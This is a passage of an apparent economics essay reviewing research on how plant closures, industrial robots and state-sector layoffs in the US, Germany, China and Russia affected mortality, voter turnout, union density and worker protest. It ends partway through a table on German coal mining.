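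Unemployment may be a poor measure of what Case and Deaton had in mind, because it can rise and fall within a few years, whereas a car plant usually closes for good. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) covers 112 counties that relied heavily on manufacturing and were in or near places with a car assembly plant in 1999. Twenty-nine were in commuting zones where a plant closed between 2002 and 2009, while in the other 83 every plant stayed open through 2016. Before the closures, opioid deaths among adults aged 18 to 65 had followed similar trends in both groups.

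Five years after a plant closed, these counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 adults than if they had followed the trend in the other counties, where the rate was about 12. The researchers describe this as an 85 percent increase, although 8.6 is only 72 percent of 12. The increase was largest among white men, at 20 deaths per 100,000 for those aged 18 to 34 and 13 for those aged 35 to 65. Counties near the same plants but less reliant on manufacturing had a much smaller increase that was not statistically significant.

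The comparison accounts for nationwide changes in the drug supply, but it cannot rule out that dealers or doctors happened to supply more drugs in the places where plants had closed. Only ten commuting zones had a closure, so a few unusual places could have influenced the result. The study also could not show whether the people who died had worked at the plants, because death certificates do not give that information.

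The same data also support Ruhm's argument. In counties whose plants stayed open, opioid deaths rose from about one per 100,000 adults in 2001 to about 12 by the time of the five-year comparison. Something other than closures, most likely the spread of opioids, must have caused most of that increase. Plant closures seem to have made a national epidemic considerably worse where they happened. Venkataramani and colleagues reach a similar view, and recommend both reducing the supply of opioids and treating addiction in the places that have lost their industries.

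## Industrial robots, turnout and trade unions

A factory that installs robots can cut jobs even if it stays open and keeps its customers. In the statistics most researchers use, an industrial robot is a machine that works without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. An elevator doesn't qualify because it does only one task.

The best-known estimates of how robots affected American jobs come from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They calculated each commuting zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries had installed, much as earlier research had done for Chinese imports. Between 1990 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. According to MIT Sloan, this lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points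 and wages by 0.77 percent in the average zone, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its area. The most exposed areas had not followed different trends before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the losses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, across the United States, each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. These effects are about half as large as their estimates for local areas, because people in other areas benefit from the cheaper goods that robots make.

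### Why German factory workers kept their jobs

Germany uses far more robots per worker than the United States, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no fall in total employment. The study compared 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014, when the average county gained an estimated 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Carmakers added more than 100 per thousand, so exposure was highest in places like Wolfsburg, where Volkswagen builds cars, and Ingolstadt, where Audi does.

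For each additional robot, a county lost an estimated 1.7 factory jobs and gained about 2 jobs elsewhere, mostly at companies that sell services such as computing, cleaning and security to other businesses. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level after accounting for chance events that affect counties with similar industries. The estimated effect on total employment is close to zero and precise enough to rule out a loss of six jobs per robot, the American figure.

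People who already worked in German factories were more likely to stay at the same plant if their area was more exposed to robots. Dauth and colleagues say this is because dismissing people in Germany is expensive, and because plants that installed robots became more productive and needed people for other tasks. Employers therefore moved workers into new roles, which tended to pay more and involve less routine work.

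The plants cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. Those who might once have started out in a car plant went into services instead. Young people in exposed areas also became more likely to choose college over an apprenticeship, so they may not have been worse off in the long run.

Average earnings among the factory workers hardly changed, but among people who had started in similar jobs, those who stayed at their plant earned more than they otherwise would have, while those who had to leave lost a lot of income. The workers who left had trouble finding other factory work because similar plants were also hiring less.

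Dauth and colleagues found that factories lost jobs mainly in areas where unions were weaker. Strong unions may have helped British dockworkers in the same way when shipping containers arrived. In Germany, though, much of the harm fell on people the factories had not yet hired, who had no bargaining power there.

The economist Steffen Müller and coauthors studied German plants that adopted robots and reached a different conclusion about age. They found no fall in employment for any age group, although turnover among low-skilled workers rose sharply. Robots displaced workers of all ages alike, and the young gained most from the new jobs. Both studies could be right, because a plant with robots may hire young people while a competitor without robots loses business and stops hiring. Only a comparison of whole areas would capture the competitor's lost hiring.

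### Deaths among middle-aged Americans

*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) used similar estimates of robot exposure to study deaths in the United States between 1993 and 2007. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that one more robot per thousand workers led to eight more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and four more per 100,000 women of the same age. At that rate, an area with 30,000 men and 30,000 women in that age group would have three or four more deaths a year. Deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease rose.

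An earlier version of the research, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, attributes only 12 percent of the rise in overdose deaths over the period to robots. Penn LDI describes this as a 12 percent increase in overdose deaths, but the figure is a share of the rise.

Robots also led more people in exposed areas to apply for disability benefits. They account for 12 percent of the rise in applications for disability insurance between 2000 and 2007, and 22 percent of the rise in applications for a related program for people with low incomes. The government rejected most of these additional applications.

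The increase in suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men was smaller in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. These men did worse in states with low minimum wages or right-to-work laws, which weaken unions. States that spend more on these programs differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the programs saved lives. Counties with more college graduates and stronger community ties also had fewer overdose deaths for the same exposure to robots. The same number of robots did more harm in some places than in others, so the deaths were not an automatic result of the technology.

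### Robots lowered turnout, but imports did not

*Robots, China and Polls* (Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues, 2021) compared how robots and Chinese imports affected turnout in American counties in the 2000, 2008 and 2016 elections. A simple comparison could mislead, because a state that weakens its unions might end up with both fewer robots and lower turnout. The researchers therefore predicted robot adoption in American industries from adoption in the same industries in five European countries.

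A study of US counties found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 percentage points, while Chinese imports did not lower it. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023), a revision by three of the same researchers, accounts for more differences between counties, including migration and spending on campaign advertising, and estimates the effect of robots at one percentage point. Robots lowered turnout in both versions, but the size of the effect depends on what the researchers adjust for.

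The table gives the 2023 version's results for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. For robots, that means about one more robot per 2,000 workers. The changes in votes cover eight years.

| | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Manufacturing employment | −1% | −5% |
| Votes for president | −1.0% | +0.6% |
| Votes for the House of Representatives | −1.3% | +1.8% |

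Neither of the estimated increases in turnout from Chinese imports is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the safest reading is that imports left turnout about the same. But the difference between the effects of robots and imports on turnout is significant in both kinds of election. Imports reduced household income at least as much as robots did and eliminated more factory jobs, so lost income can't explain why only robots reduced turnout.

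There were about 1,500 adult citizens for every thousand workers, so one percentage point of turnout is 15 voters per thousand workers. (Chugunova and colleagues give 13, apparently because of rounding.) Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its area, so robots seem to have discouraged many people from voting who had not lost work themselves. The researchers also calculate that robots reduced the national vote by about a million in each eight-year period. That figure is much less certain, because differences between counties can't show what happened to the country as a whole.

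The researchers used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, to find out who had stopped voting. A person's current job is a poor guide to the risk they faced from robots, since someone may be driving a truck only because a robot took over their factory job. So the researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have entered in the 1980s, based on age, sex, education, where they grew up, and their father's job and education. They then scored each occupation by how closely its tasks matched the text of robot patents.

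People whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points less likely to have voted in the last presidential election. On average, 71 percent had voted. They were also less likely to say that most people can be trusted. Working in an industry that competed with Chinese imports made no clear difference to voting or trust.

Twelve points is a very large effect, and robots may not account for all of it. People whose fathers did manual work may vote less for reasons unrelated to automation. The study adjusted for people's own schooling and income, but it used family background to estimate their exposure to robots, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of robots from that of family background.

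### Layoffs that seem inevitable

Chugunova and colleagues think that people are less likely to vote about a problem if they believe the government can't solve it. They start from a standard formula for whether voting is worth the trouble:

*value of voting = benefit if your candidate wins × chance that your vote decides the election + satisfaction from voting − cost of voting*

The chance of deciding the election and the cost of voting should be the same whether someone lost their job to a robot or to a Chinese factory, so the researchers concentrate on the benefit people expect from the result and the satisfaction they get from voting. People who think no government can stop automation will expect little benefit from any candidate. If one party campaigns against Chinese imports, its supporters may also enjoy voting for it. Taken literally, the formula gives the expected benefit almost no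 weight, because a single vote hardly ever decides a national election. The explanation therefore works only if people act as though their vote matters more than it does.

In early 2021 the researchers ran an online experiment with 835 Americans to see whether people think differently about the two causes of job loss. Everyone read a newspaper-style article about layoffs at a factory. One version blamed labor-saving technology, another blamed foreign competition, particularly from China, and a third blamed restructuring by managers. The table shows how many people in each group chose some of the answers.

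| | Technology | Foreign competition | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| The workers should look for a new job right away | 42% | 53% | 60% |
| The workers should first retrain for another occupation | 28% | 20% | 17% |

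People thought the layoffs would do about the same damage whatever had caused them. But they were much less likely to think the federal government could have prevented layoffs caused by technology, and they put more of the burden of adjusting on the workers, who would have to retrain.

The experiment shows that people hold these beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs keep anyone from voting. People in all three groups strongly agreed that voting is important. Those who read about technology were also the most likely to say that politicians pay too little attention to the problem, which would be surprising if they had given up on politics. The participants were 36 on average and leaned slightly liberal, and most did not work in the industries with the most robots.

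The British coalfields are also hard to explain with the theory. Miners knew that the government was closing their pits and had forced it to back down before, yet people in the coalfields are now less likely than similar people elsewhere to say they intend to vote. Perhaps people withdraw from politics both when they think the government can't help and when they have asked for its help and failed to get it.

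Politicians may have contributed to the fall in turnout. Campaigns showed fewer and cheaper presidential television ads in areas exposed to robots, but not in areas exposed to Chinese imports. Ads in areas with more robots were more likely to link jobs to trade, and less likely to discuss jobs without mentioning trade. Campaigns may neglect these places because fewer people vote there, or people may not vote because nobody is talking about their problems, and each would reinforce the other. The 2021 version suggests that someone other than politicians may have to start a public discussion about how to respond.

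The researchers also warn that the way politicians respond to the people who do vote could lead to more automation. If voters worried about imports win tariffs, companies that can no longer buy cheap foreign parts have more reason to install robots. Workers threatened by automation would then be worse off, partly because they had voted less.

### Support for the radical right

Automation can also change how people vote. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research that found support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in the American areas most exposed to robots. In Europe, radical-right parties did better in more exposed regions, and people in jobs that are easier to automate were more likely to support them.

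These findings are compatible with lower turnout. If workers who used to vote for the left stay home, the right's share of the vote rises even if nobody changes sides. The surveys of individuals suggest that turnout is not the full explanation, since the people most at risk were themselves more likely to support the radical right.

It isn't obvious why people hurt by automation would choose radical-right parties, which are often vague or skeptical about redistribution and tend not to support job training and similar programs. Agnolin and colleagues suggest that the decline of unions is part of the reason. Unions encourage their members to see politics as a conflict between workers and employers, and workers without a union are more likely to choose a party for cultural reasons, such as its position on immigration.

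The researchers' own election data offer only modest support for this idea. They compared European electoral districts within the same country and election. Where union density was 10 points higher, mainstream left parties got about 8.6 percentage points more of the vote, mainstream right parties about 10 points less, and radical-right parties about one point less. Districts with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so the unions may not have caused even the small gap in support for the radical right.

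### How robots reduce union membership

Robots could shrink unions either by persuading members to leave or by moving jobs to industries where few people ever join. Suppose that everyone in a region works in a car plant or a warehouse, and that 40 percent of the car workers and 10 percent of the warehouse workers belong to a union. If 30 percent of the region's workers build cars, its union density is:

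*0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 percent*

If robots reduce the car plants' share of workers to 20 percent and warehouses make up the difference, density becomes:

*0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percent*

Density has fallen by three points, although car workers and warehouse workers are each as likely to be members as they were before.

Agnolin and colleagues studied 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union density fell faster in regions more exposed to robots. They found no clear evidence that it fell faster in industries that installed more robots.

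Robot exposure had a small effect on union density. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered a region's density by about a third of a standard deviation. This amounts to only about 0.18 percentage points, because the comparison leaves out lasting differences between regions and changes that affected a whole country. Density in the 15 countries was falling by about 0.38 points a year, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

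The German evidence helps explain why union density might hold steady inside automated industries. If a plant cuts jobs by hiring fewer people, its existing workers stay, and they are more likely to be union members than new recruits are. The union gets smaller as these workers retire, but the share of workers who belong to it need not fall.

The evidence that members did not leave their unions is weaker than the evidence that union density fell. The main estimate for industries is close to zero, but its margin of error, about one percentage point in either direction, is much larger than the regional effect. A simpler estimate is more precise and shows a slight rise in density, but it doesn't account for the possibility that companies install robots because their workers are well organized.

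The researchers' measure of density also makes it hard to detect people leaving. Few European countries publish membership figures for regions or industries, so the researchers had to estimate them. They used a large survey to calculate how likely each type of worker was to belong to a union, based on age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region. Then they used census data to count the workers of each type in each place. The estimates closely matched other regional figures available for Norway, Finland and Britain.

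But the main version assumes that membership follows the same trend for every type of worker in a country, so a region's estimated membership can depart from the national trend almost only when its mix of workers changes. If car workers in one heavily automated region had left their union in large numbers, the researchers would mostly have missed it. They got similar results when they let trends differ between groups of industries, which is reassuring, but that version would also miss departures confined to a few regions.

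How factory job losses affect union density depends partly on which other employers are hiring. In the United States, Chinese imports led some women to move into health care and education, where unions are stronger.

Balcazar's *Unions and robots* offers a different explanation, based on American data from 2004 to 2014. When an employer can replace workers with machines, a union has less bargaining power, and workers have more to lose by joining one. A growing supply of skilled workers makes the problem worse. In this explanation, robots weaken the unions that remain, whereas in the European study they mainly shift people into non-union jobs.

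Both explanations could be correct. In much of Europe, collective agreements often cover non-members, so a worker may have little to gain or lose by leaving the union. American unions usually bargain with one employer at a time, which makes a threat to automate a particular plant more effective. Strong unions may also lead companies to install more robots, because high wages make machines cheap by comparison. Agnolin and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why simple comparisons understate the harm that robots do to unions.

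### Unions and whom politicians answer to

Unions give workers leverage over governments as well as employers. They can offer politicians volunteers, donations and votes in return for support. Balcazar argues that a smaller union has less to offer, and that members of Congress in areas exposed to robots became less responsive to what unions wanted. Responsiveness fell most where the supply of skilled workers had grown. The fall was particularly clear on policies to compensate people hurt by foreign competition, according to Agnolin and colleagues' description of the results. Research on Chinese imports had found a similar pattern.

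Agnolin and colleagues also review evidence on how unions affect ordinary political participation. Union members know more about politics, discuss it more and are more likely to vote. Some of this may reflect who joins unions. Stronger evidence comes from the United States, where research found that weakening unions reduced turnout and the Democratic share of the vote. Automation also appears to discourage political participation less where union membership is high and among wealthier people.

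If unions help keep turnout up, robots may have lowered turnout partly by weakening unions. Chugunova and colleagues did not test this explanation. Chinese imports also weakened manufacturing unions but left turnout unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation unless the growth of unions in health care and education made up for the losses.

Unions also affect people who never join them. Some employers raise pay to discourage their workers from organizing, and unions campaign for policies that would help people in similar jobs elsewhere. According to research cited by Agnolin and colleagues, politicians in places with strong unions are more attentive to low-income constituents. When a union shrinks because a plant has stopped hiring, cleaners and shop workers with no connection to the plant may also lose influence.

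Unions also train people for politics. Many union officers have later run for public office, and as American unions declined, fewer legislators came from working-class jobs. Agnolin's doctoral thesis found that in American areas more exposed to automation, fewer political candidates come from the occupations that automation affects most. People in those areas who still vote may therefore find it harder to choose a candidate who has done their kind of work.

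## Mass layoffs from state industry in China and Russia

Chinese state workers who lost their jobs around 2000 had fewer ways to object than laid-off workers in Britain or the United States. They could not vote the government out or form an independent union, and China had removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Human Rights Watch's *Paying the Price* (2002) quotes a legal scholar who said at the time that because "Chinese enterprises belong to the people", workers didn't need the right to strike.

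Those enterprises paid low wages but provided a job for life, nearly free housing, health care and a pension, together known as the "iron rice bowl". By the 1990s many were losing money to private and foreign competitors. The political scientist William Hurst writes in *Xiagang* that managers in the northeast had been laying people off since the 1980s but hid it because unemployment was embarrassing in a socialist country. In September 1997 a Communist Party congress openly endorsed layoffs under the slogan "cutting workers to increase efficiency". Firms received layoff quotas, and some had to cut workers they needed. Most of the layoffs that were new, rather than newly admitted, happened in cities with fairly healthy economies, such as Shanghai and Nanjing.

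Between 1996 and 2000, China's state enterprises shed 31.4 million workers, or 28 percent of their workforce. Collectively owned urban firms lost another 15.2 million, about half of theirs. *Urban–rural social security, adult children's layoffs and older parents' health* puts state-sector employment at 106.6 million in 1991 and 64.3 million in 2006. Nobody knows exactly how many jobs disappeared each year, because some people officials first counted as laid off in 1998 had long been out of work.

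### Laid off but still on the books

Most of these workers had a status called *xiagang*, or "stepping down from the post". They stopped working but stayed on the company's books, and were not officially unemployed. Rules issued in 1998 required the company to pay them a monthly stipend and part of their medical costs, and to set up a re-employment center where they could spend up to three years. Companies in trouble often failed to pay. The re-employment services told skilled, middle-aged workers that only unskilled jobs were available.

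The government began phasing out the status in 2001. Laid-off workers were supposed to register as unemployed and claim insurance, but many employers had not paid their contributions. Companies also offered one-time severance payments based on years of service. In the northeastern city of Shenyang, the rate was 470 yuan per year of service, so thirty years' work came to 14,100 yuan, or about $1,700. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee reports in *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class* that many workers rejected the idea that anyone could put a price on those years.

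The last resort was the minimum living allowance, or *dibao*, for city residents whose income fell below a local threshold. In Liaoyang, an industrial city of 1.8 million people, this was 182 yuan ($22) a month, and some people who qualified did not receive it. Over the following decade the allowance became a broader program that no longer depended on a person's former employer.

The *xiagang* status kept the official unemployment rate low, much as incapacity benefits did in the British coalfields. In 2001 Liaoyang's registered unemployment rate was 3.4 percent, but 27 percent of its workers were "not at their post". In the coal city of Fushun, the figures were 2.7 percent and 43 percent.

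### The protests in Liaoyang and Daqing

The Liaoyang Ferroalloy Factory once employed about 12,000 people. It stopped paying into its workers' pension and medical funds in 1995, and by early 2002 it owed some of them two years' wages. The workers accused the director, Fan Yicheng, and a former mayor, Gong Shangwu, of looting the plant. They petitioned authorities from the local courts to the central government for four years. In May 2000 they blocked the highway to Shenyang, and police beat them. Some then marched with a banner reading "Being owed money is not a crime".

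By law, the factory could not declare bankruptcy without the approval of its workers' congress. When the congress met in October 2001, riot police waited outside and plainclothes officers supervised the voting. China Labour Bulletin's *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* (2003) says that officials tore up ballots opposing the bankruptcy plan, which passed.

In March 2002 Gong told a television reporter that Liaoyang had no unemployed people. About 17,000 workers from several factories then marched through the city over two days. They wanted back wages, pensions and severance pay, a corruption investigation, and Gong's resignation. City leaders met their representatives and promised that nobody would be arrested. Five days later police seized Yao Fuxin, a laid-off steelworker and one of the movement's leaders. As many as 30,000 people marched the next day to demand his release, and police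 soon arrested three more representatives.

Within about two weeks of the first march, Ferroalloy workers had reportedly received half their back wages and part of their severance pay. Over the following months the authorities paid more of the arrears in installments, covered some medical bills and issued pension insurance cards. They also gave the poorest families a few hundred yuan or sacks of flour. The party's anti-corruption investigators came from Beijing, and several officials lost their posts. A court sentenced Fan to thirteen years in prison for smuggling and for negligence that led to the loss of state property.

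The protest leaders went to prison too. Yao received seven years and Xiao Yunliang, a fellow organizer, received four, both for subversion. Chinese officials had earlier told international bodies that the detained leaders had burned cars and planned terrorism. But the chairman of Liaoyang's official trade union denied that there had been any violence, and a city security officer, when pressed, could recall only that the protesters had taken all the steamed bread from the government canteen.

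Oil workers in Daqing, farther north, had received a better deal. Their company had offered some 80,000 people severance payments of up to about 100,000 yuan ($12,500). Workers say they accepted because managers told them they had no choice and promised them the same treatment at retirement as colleagues who stayed. Then their pension and medical premiums rose by 46 percent, and in February 2002 the company stopped a heating subsidy worth 3,000 yuan a year. By March 4 about 50,000 people had joined protests led by a union committee that the workers had set up illegally. Protesters held up a Russia-bound train for half an hour, hoping that foreign passengers would spread the news.

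Police detained at least 60 people in Daqing, most of them briefly, and by August had not formally charged anyone. The company also put pressure on the protesters through its remaining employees, withholding their March bonus and telling them to ask the protesters why. China Labour Bulletin says the authorities settled the dispute fairly quickly with inducements and concessions, but Human Rights Watch reports a crowd of 20,000 outside the company's headquarters in mid-May. It isn't clear how much the company gave back.

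### What leverage was left

Miners in Fushun had far more leverage before they lost their jobs. When a mine planned to lay off 20,000 of them in 1994, they petitioned and slowed production until the provincial government promised that everyone would keep their job and pay. By 2000 one of the city's mines had cut 24,000 of its 30,000 workers. In March 2002 thousands of former miners and factory workers blocked the railway. Officials gave each protester 75 yuan, about $9, and sent armed police to remove those who wouldn't leave. These protesters could no longer slow production, but that was probably not the only reason they won so little, since coal was in oversupply by then and Beijing openly backed layoffs.

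Human Rights Watch argues that the authorities could usually wait for such protests to fade because the protests did not affect production. The protesters could still threaten public order, which the government had reason to fear more than the immediate disruption because unrest could spread to people who were still working. This had happened in Poland, where a workers' movement helped bring down a communist government. Many of Daqing's laid-off workers had relatives among the employed oil workers, who produced 30 percent of China's oil.

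They also had a moral claim that was awkward for the government to reject. China's constitution describes the country as a socialist state led by the working class. The marchers in Liaoyang carried a huge portrait of Mao Zedong and quoted the bankruptcy and trade union laws. Lee thinks these appeals to legal rights mattered as much as nostalgia for socialism. Organizers put elderly people at the front because they thought police would be less willing to arrest them.

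The government was harsher with people who organized employed workers. In May 2002 a court in Sichuan sentenced two men to ten and eleven years for helping steelworkers win back wages. Liaoyang's leaders, who had brought together workers from about twenty factories, also received heavier punishments than the protesters in Daqing. Prosecutors had accused the Liaoyang leaders of involvement in a banned political party, so their organizing may not have been the only reason. Still, workers with more leverage seem to have faced more repression as well as won more concessions.

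Protests on Liaoyang's scale were rare. In the surrounding province of Liaoning, police recorded about ten incidents a day on average between 2000 and 2002, each with around ninety people. Lee calls this "cellular activism" and attributes it partly to government policy. Each group had its own claim, such as an unpaid stipend or a promised supplement to a pension. Beijing had handed responsibility for state firms to managers and local governments, so workers mostly blamed them. Many workers had also bought their company apartments cheaply, which protected them from destitution and gave them something to lose.

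The marches in Liaoyang probably led to the payments, since four years of petitions had not. But most of the money the Ferroalloy workers received was already owed to them. The bankruptcy was not reversed, and most of those who had lost their jobs did not get them back. Lee concludes that unrest failed to challenge the political system but created pressure for better welfare programs. The expansion of the minimum living allowance fits that account, although the government would have needed to replace company welfare even without protests. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, suggests that people learned from such upheavals that adapting was the only response the state would permit, and that this may explain some of China's apparent enthusiasm for AI.

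### Earnings and health after the layoffs

Many laid-off workers who found new jobs earned much less than before. One furnace technician in Liaoyang had made 1,200 yuan a month. His best offer afterward was 300 yuan without benefits, so he repaired shoes on the street. The official union advertised jobs for skilled workers at 450 to 650 yuan for a 66-hour week with no days off.

*How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* used a late-2001 survey of five large cities. Unemployment was above 10 percent in all five, and labor force participation had fallen by 8 percent since 1996. Older workers and women were especially likely to lose their jobs. Health benefits had shrunk sharply, and public assistance reached few of the people who needed it. *Liberalization to Inequality* (Xu and Zuo, 2023) measured each place's exposure to the reforms by the initial share of local jobs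 in state and collective firms. Between 1992 and 2004, employment fell faster and incomes grew more slowly in the more exposed places.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reluctant Entrepreneurs*, found that companies founded by people laid off from state firms performed better than companies founded at other times. They attribute this to the benefits of state jobs, which had kept many highly skilled people from starting a business. The result is weak evidence about the typical laid-off worker. In Daqing, many former oil workers followed official advice to open small businesses, which quickly failed and used up their severance pay.

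The evidence on health also points to lasting harm. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, followed 3,494 state workers in a survey that ran from 1991 to 2015. At any given time, those who had lost their jobs were about 50 percent more likely to die than those who had not. Among people who lost their jobs in their thirties, the risk was two and a half times as high. Song and Connelly (2022), in *Involuntary Job Loss and Gendered Health Outcomes*, found that among former state workers over 45, those who had lost their jobs rated their health 0.12 points lower on a five-point scale than those who had not.

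Song and Lim treat the layoffs as a natural experiment because government policy caused them, not the workers' poor health. This is only partly convincing, because quotas set how many people a company had to cut but managers chose whom, and they may have picked people who were already unwell. The estimated increase is also much larger than the 7 to 17 percent that researchers found among men laid off in Pennsylvania. Chinese workers may have suffered more because they lost their health coverage along with their pay, but some of the difference could come from managers laying off less healthy workers.

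### Fast and slow privatization in Russian towns

Russia sold its state enterprises sooner than China did, and often much faster. Its death rate rose steeply at about the same time, with an estimated 4 million extra premature deaths between 1990 and 1995. Working-age men had the largest increase.

*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (2017) tested whether the speed of privatization affected death rates. Azarova, Irdam and colleagues studied towns in European Russia with 5,000 to 100,000 people, where one enterprise employed more than 7.5 percent of all residents and no other was a third as large. These enterprises often ran the town's housing, clinics and day care too. In ten "fast" towns, the main enterprise privatized at least 90 percent of its shares within two years. In ten "slow" towns, it never privatized as much as half within two years. They matched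 the towns on eight characteristics from before or just after the reforms began, including death rates, income, pollution and alcohol poisoning.

They reconstructed the deaths by asking surviving relatives, a method that the demographer William Brass developed for countries with poor records. In late 2014 and early 2015, interviewers followed random routes through each town and stopped at every fourth household. They asked people about their parents, their two oldest siblings and, where relevant, a first husband or long-term male partner. For each relative, they recorded whether and when the person had died, along with their work, education, drinking and smoking. The 13,932 interviews covered 38,339 relatives. About half of these relatives were the right age, had lived in the towns for most of the 1990s and had complete information.

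Among the men who qualified, 534 of 5,018 (10.6 percent) in the fast towns died between 1992 and the end of 1998, compared with 656 of 7,068 (9.3 percent) in the slow towns. That is about 14 more deaths per 1,000 men in the fast towns. The table shows how much higher mortality was in the fast towns after various adjustments, with the margin of error in parentheses.

| Version of the analysis | Men | Women |
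|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for age | 15% (3 to 29) | 16% (−5 to 40) |
| Also for education and occupation | 17% (5 to 31) | 17% (−3 to 42) |
| Also for poverty, marriage, smoking and drinking | 13% (1 to 26) | 18% (−3 to 43) |
| Education and occupation, allowing for other differences between towns | 17% (1 to 36) | 20% (−8 to 56) |
| Education and occupation, first five years after privatization | 21% (8 to 37) | 24% (1 to 51) |

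The estimates for women are as large as those for men but less certain, because far fewer of the women had died. Two further checks support the result. Mortality did not differ between the two groups of towns from 1985 to 1991, before privatization. It also didn't differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s.

The study covers only twenty towns, and the result for men is barely significant after adjusting for other differences between the towns. It also leaves out people who moved away and families with no survivors to interview. People may misremember events from twenty years earlier, although there's no obvious reason they would do so more in the fast towns.

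### Alcohol and other causes

Heavy drinking accounts for as much as 30 percent of male deaths in Russia by some estimates. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that falling alcohol prices between 1990 and 1994 were the main cause of the rise in mortality. Cheaper vodka could explain a national increase, but it would explain the gap between matched towns only if prices had fallen more in the towns that privatized quickly. Azarova and colleagues could not check this because no price data existed for individual towns.

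Both explanations could be right, because men who had lost their security may have drunk more. In the fast towns, 15 percent of men drank at least several times a week, compared with 12 percent in the slow towns. Adjusting for drinking, smoking, poverty and marriage reduced the mortality gap from 17 to 13 percent, which suggests that most of the gap had other causes.

But the data on drinking are weak because they describe the drinking habits of the dead at the time they died and those of the survivors in 2014 or 2015. Men who had given up alcohol had much lower mortality than men who drank a couple of times a year, perhaps because the survivors had up to twenty more years to quit.

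Unemployment doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Men who did not work in the 1990s had higher mortality, but they made up 13 percent of the men in both groups of towns. Russian enterprises often kept people on the payroll even when they had little work for them. The researchers suggest that fast privatization may have harmed people through stress and the loss of company services, which passed to local governments that could not afford them. They had no data on those services, so they could not test this.

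Three of the same researchers had earlier compared whole countries and linked mass privatization to a 12.8 percent rise in male death rates. Critics objected that countries differ in too many ways, and that national averages can't show which people were affected. The town study largely answers the second objection but only partly answers the first, because the reasons for selling some enterprises faster than others may also have affected the towns' health.

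### Does slower change do less harm?

The Russian results suggest that it can, but they concern how fast the state gave up its shares rather than how fast people lost their jobs. Slower privatization may have given local governments time to take over clinics and housing, or families time to adjust. If so, a town that suddenly loses its employer's services could be harmed even if few people are laid off.

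There is also a case for moving quickly. IZA World of Labor's *Worker displacement in transition economies and in China* points out that layoffs release people and money from firms that cannot survive, and that many displaced workers soon find jobs in growing industries. They are less likely to do so in a town with only one large employer. Fast privatization may not have helped firms much either. Azarova and colleagues cite research finding that rapidly privatized companies innovated less, employed fewer people and paid less tax.

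China's layoffs were not especially gradual, although the country is often described as the gradual reformer. Giles (2008) notes that the government put off restructuring state firms until the mid-1990s, and that urban employment fell sharply after 1997. Postponing layoffs helps workers only if new jobs or better welfare programs arrive in the meantime. The Fushun miners who stopped the layoffs in 1994 delayed them by a few years. In 1999 the bankruptcy of a single state mine put close to 100,000 of the city's miners out of work, and two years later planners were still looking for industries to replace coal.

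## Negotiated coal closures in Germany and Spain

The Ruhr, an industrial region in western Germany, took about sixty years to close its coal mines. In 1957 it had 140 of the country's 173 hard coal mines and about 500,000 miners, according to the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2021). Its coal then began losing customers to imported oil and cheaper American coal, and the last mine closed in December 2018. Unions, companies and governments bargained over the decline throughout. *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) reports that no miner became unemployed as a direct result of the decline, and that each one either retired early or moved to another job.

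### How the Ruhr ran down its mines

Political leaders, mining companies and unions coordinated their decisions about coal. From 1964 until 2005, an informal group drawn from every party in the state parliament spoke for the industry and its workers. Workers' representatives also sat on the boards of coal and steel companies. One guiding principle in the early decades was that "no miner shall be unemployed".

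According to Vranicar, writing for an environmental campaign, the mining company Ruhrkohle AG relocated miners or retired them early when pits closed. The state and the social security system added payments to help them adjust. Relocation gets harder as the number of pits falls, so early retirement probably became more important over time.

In 2007 the German government decided to end coal subsidies by 2018. The companies, the unions and the federal and state governments then signed an agreement on how to manage the last closures. According to WRI's *Germany*, workers under the agreement gave up pay raises and shared shifts to avoid layoffs, and miners with at least 20 years' service could qualify for early retirement.

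The table shows the decline of hard coal mining in Germany as a whole.

| | Mines | Workers | Coal mined (million tons) | Coal per worker per shift underground (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 173 | 607,300 | 150 | 1,599 |
| 1970 | 69 | 252,700 | 114 | 3,755 |
| 1980 | 39 | 186,800 | 88 | 3,948 |
| 1990 | 27 | 130,300 | 71 | 5,008 |
| 2000 | 12 | 58,100 | 34 | 6,685 |
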